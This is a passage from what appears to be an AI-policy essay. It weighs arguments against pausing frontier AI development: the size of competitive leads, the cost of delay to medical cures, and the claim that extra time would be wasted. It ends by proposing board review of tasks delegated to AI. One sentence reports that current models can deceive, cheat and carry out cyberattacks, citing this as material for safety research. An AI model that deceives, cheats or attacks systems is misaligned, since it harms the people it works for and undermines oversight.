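The main argument against slowing down is that less careful developers would catch up. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's warning that this "could leave everyone less safe". Parekh reports Amodei's view that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each new model doubled the pace of research, a 90-day wait would set a developer back 45 days per generation, and four generations would use up a six-month lead. The same lead would last about 27 generations if each model increased the pace by only 8%.

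Delay also harms people who need cures that AI could help find. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

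Another objection is that developers might waste the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks it is now outdated because current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers real failures to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

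Häggström draws a stronger conclusion from the same danger, that a company on track to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Whether stopping would help depends largely on the competitors, who might take the warning seriously or might hire the company's researchers and carry on.

These objections are much weaker against joint approval and reserved steps. Within a few weeks, and without pausing research, a company could list what it has delegated, check which human reviews still happen, and put the result to its board. It might lose some time if the board restored a human check, but it would know what benefit the check provided.
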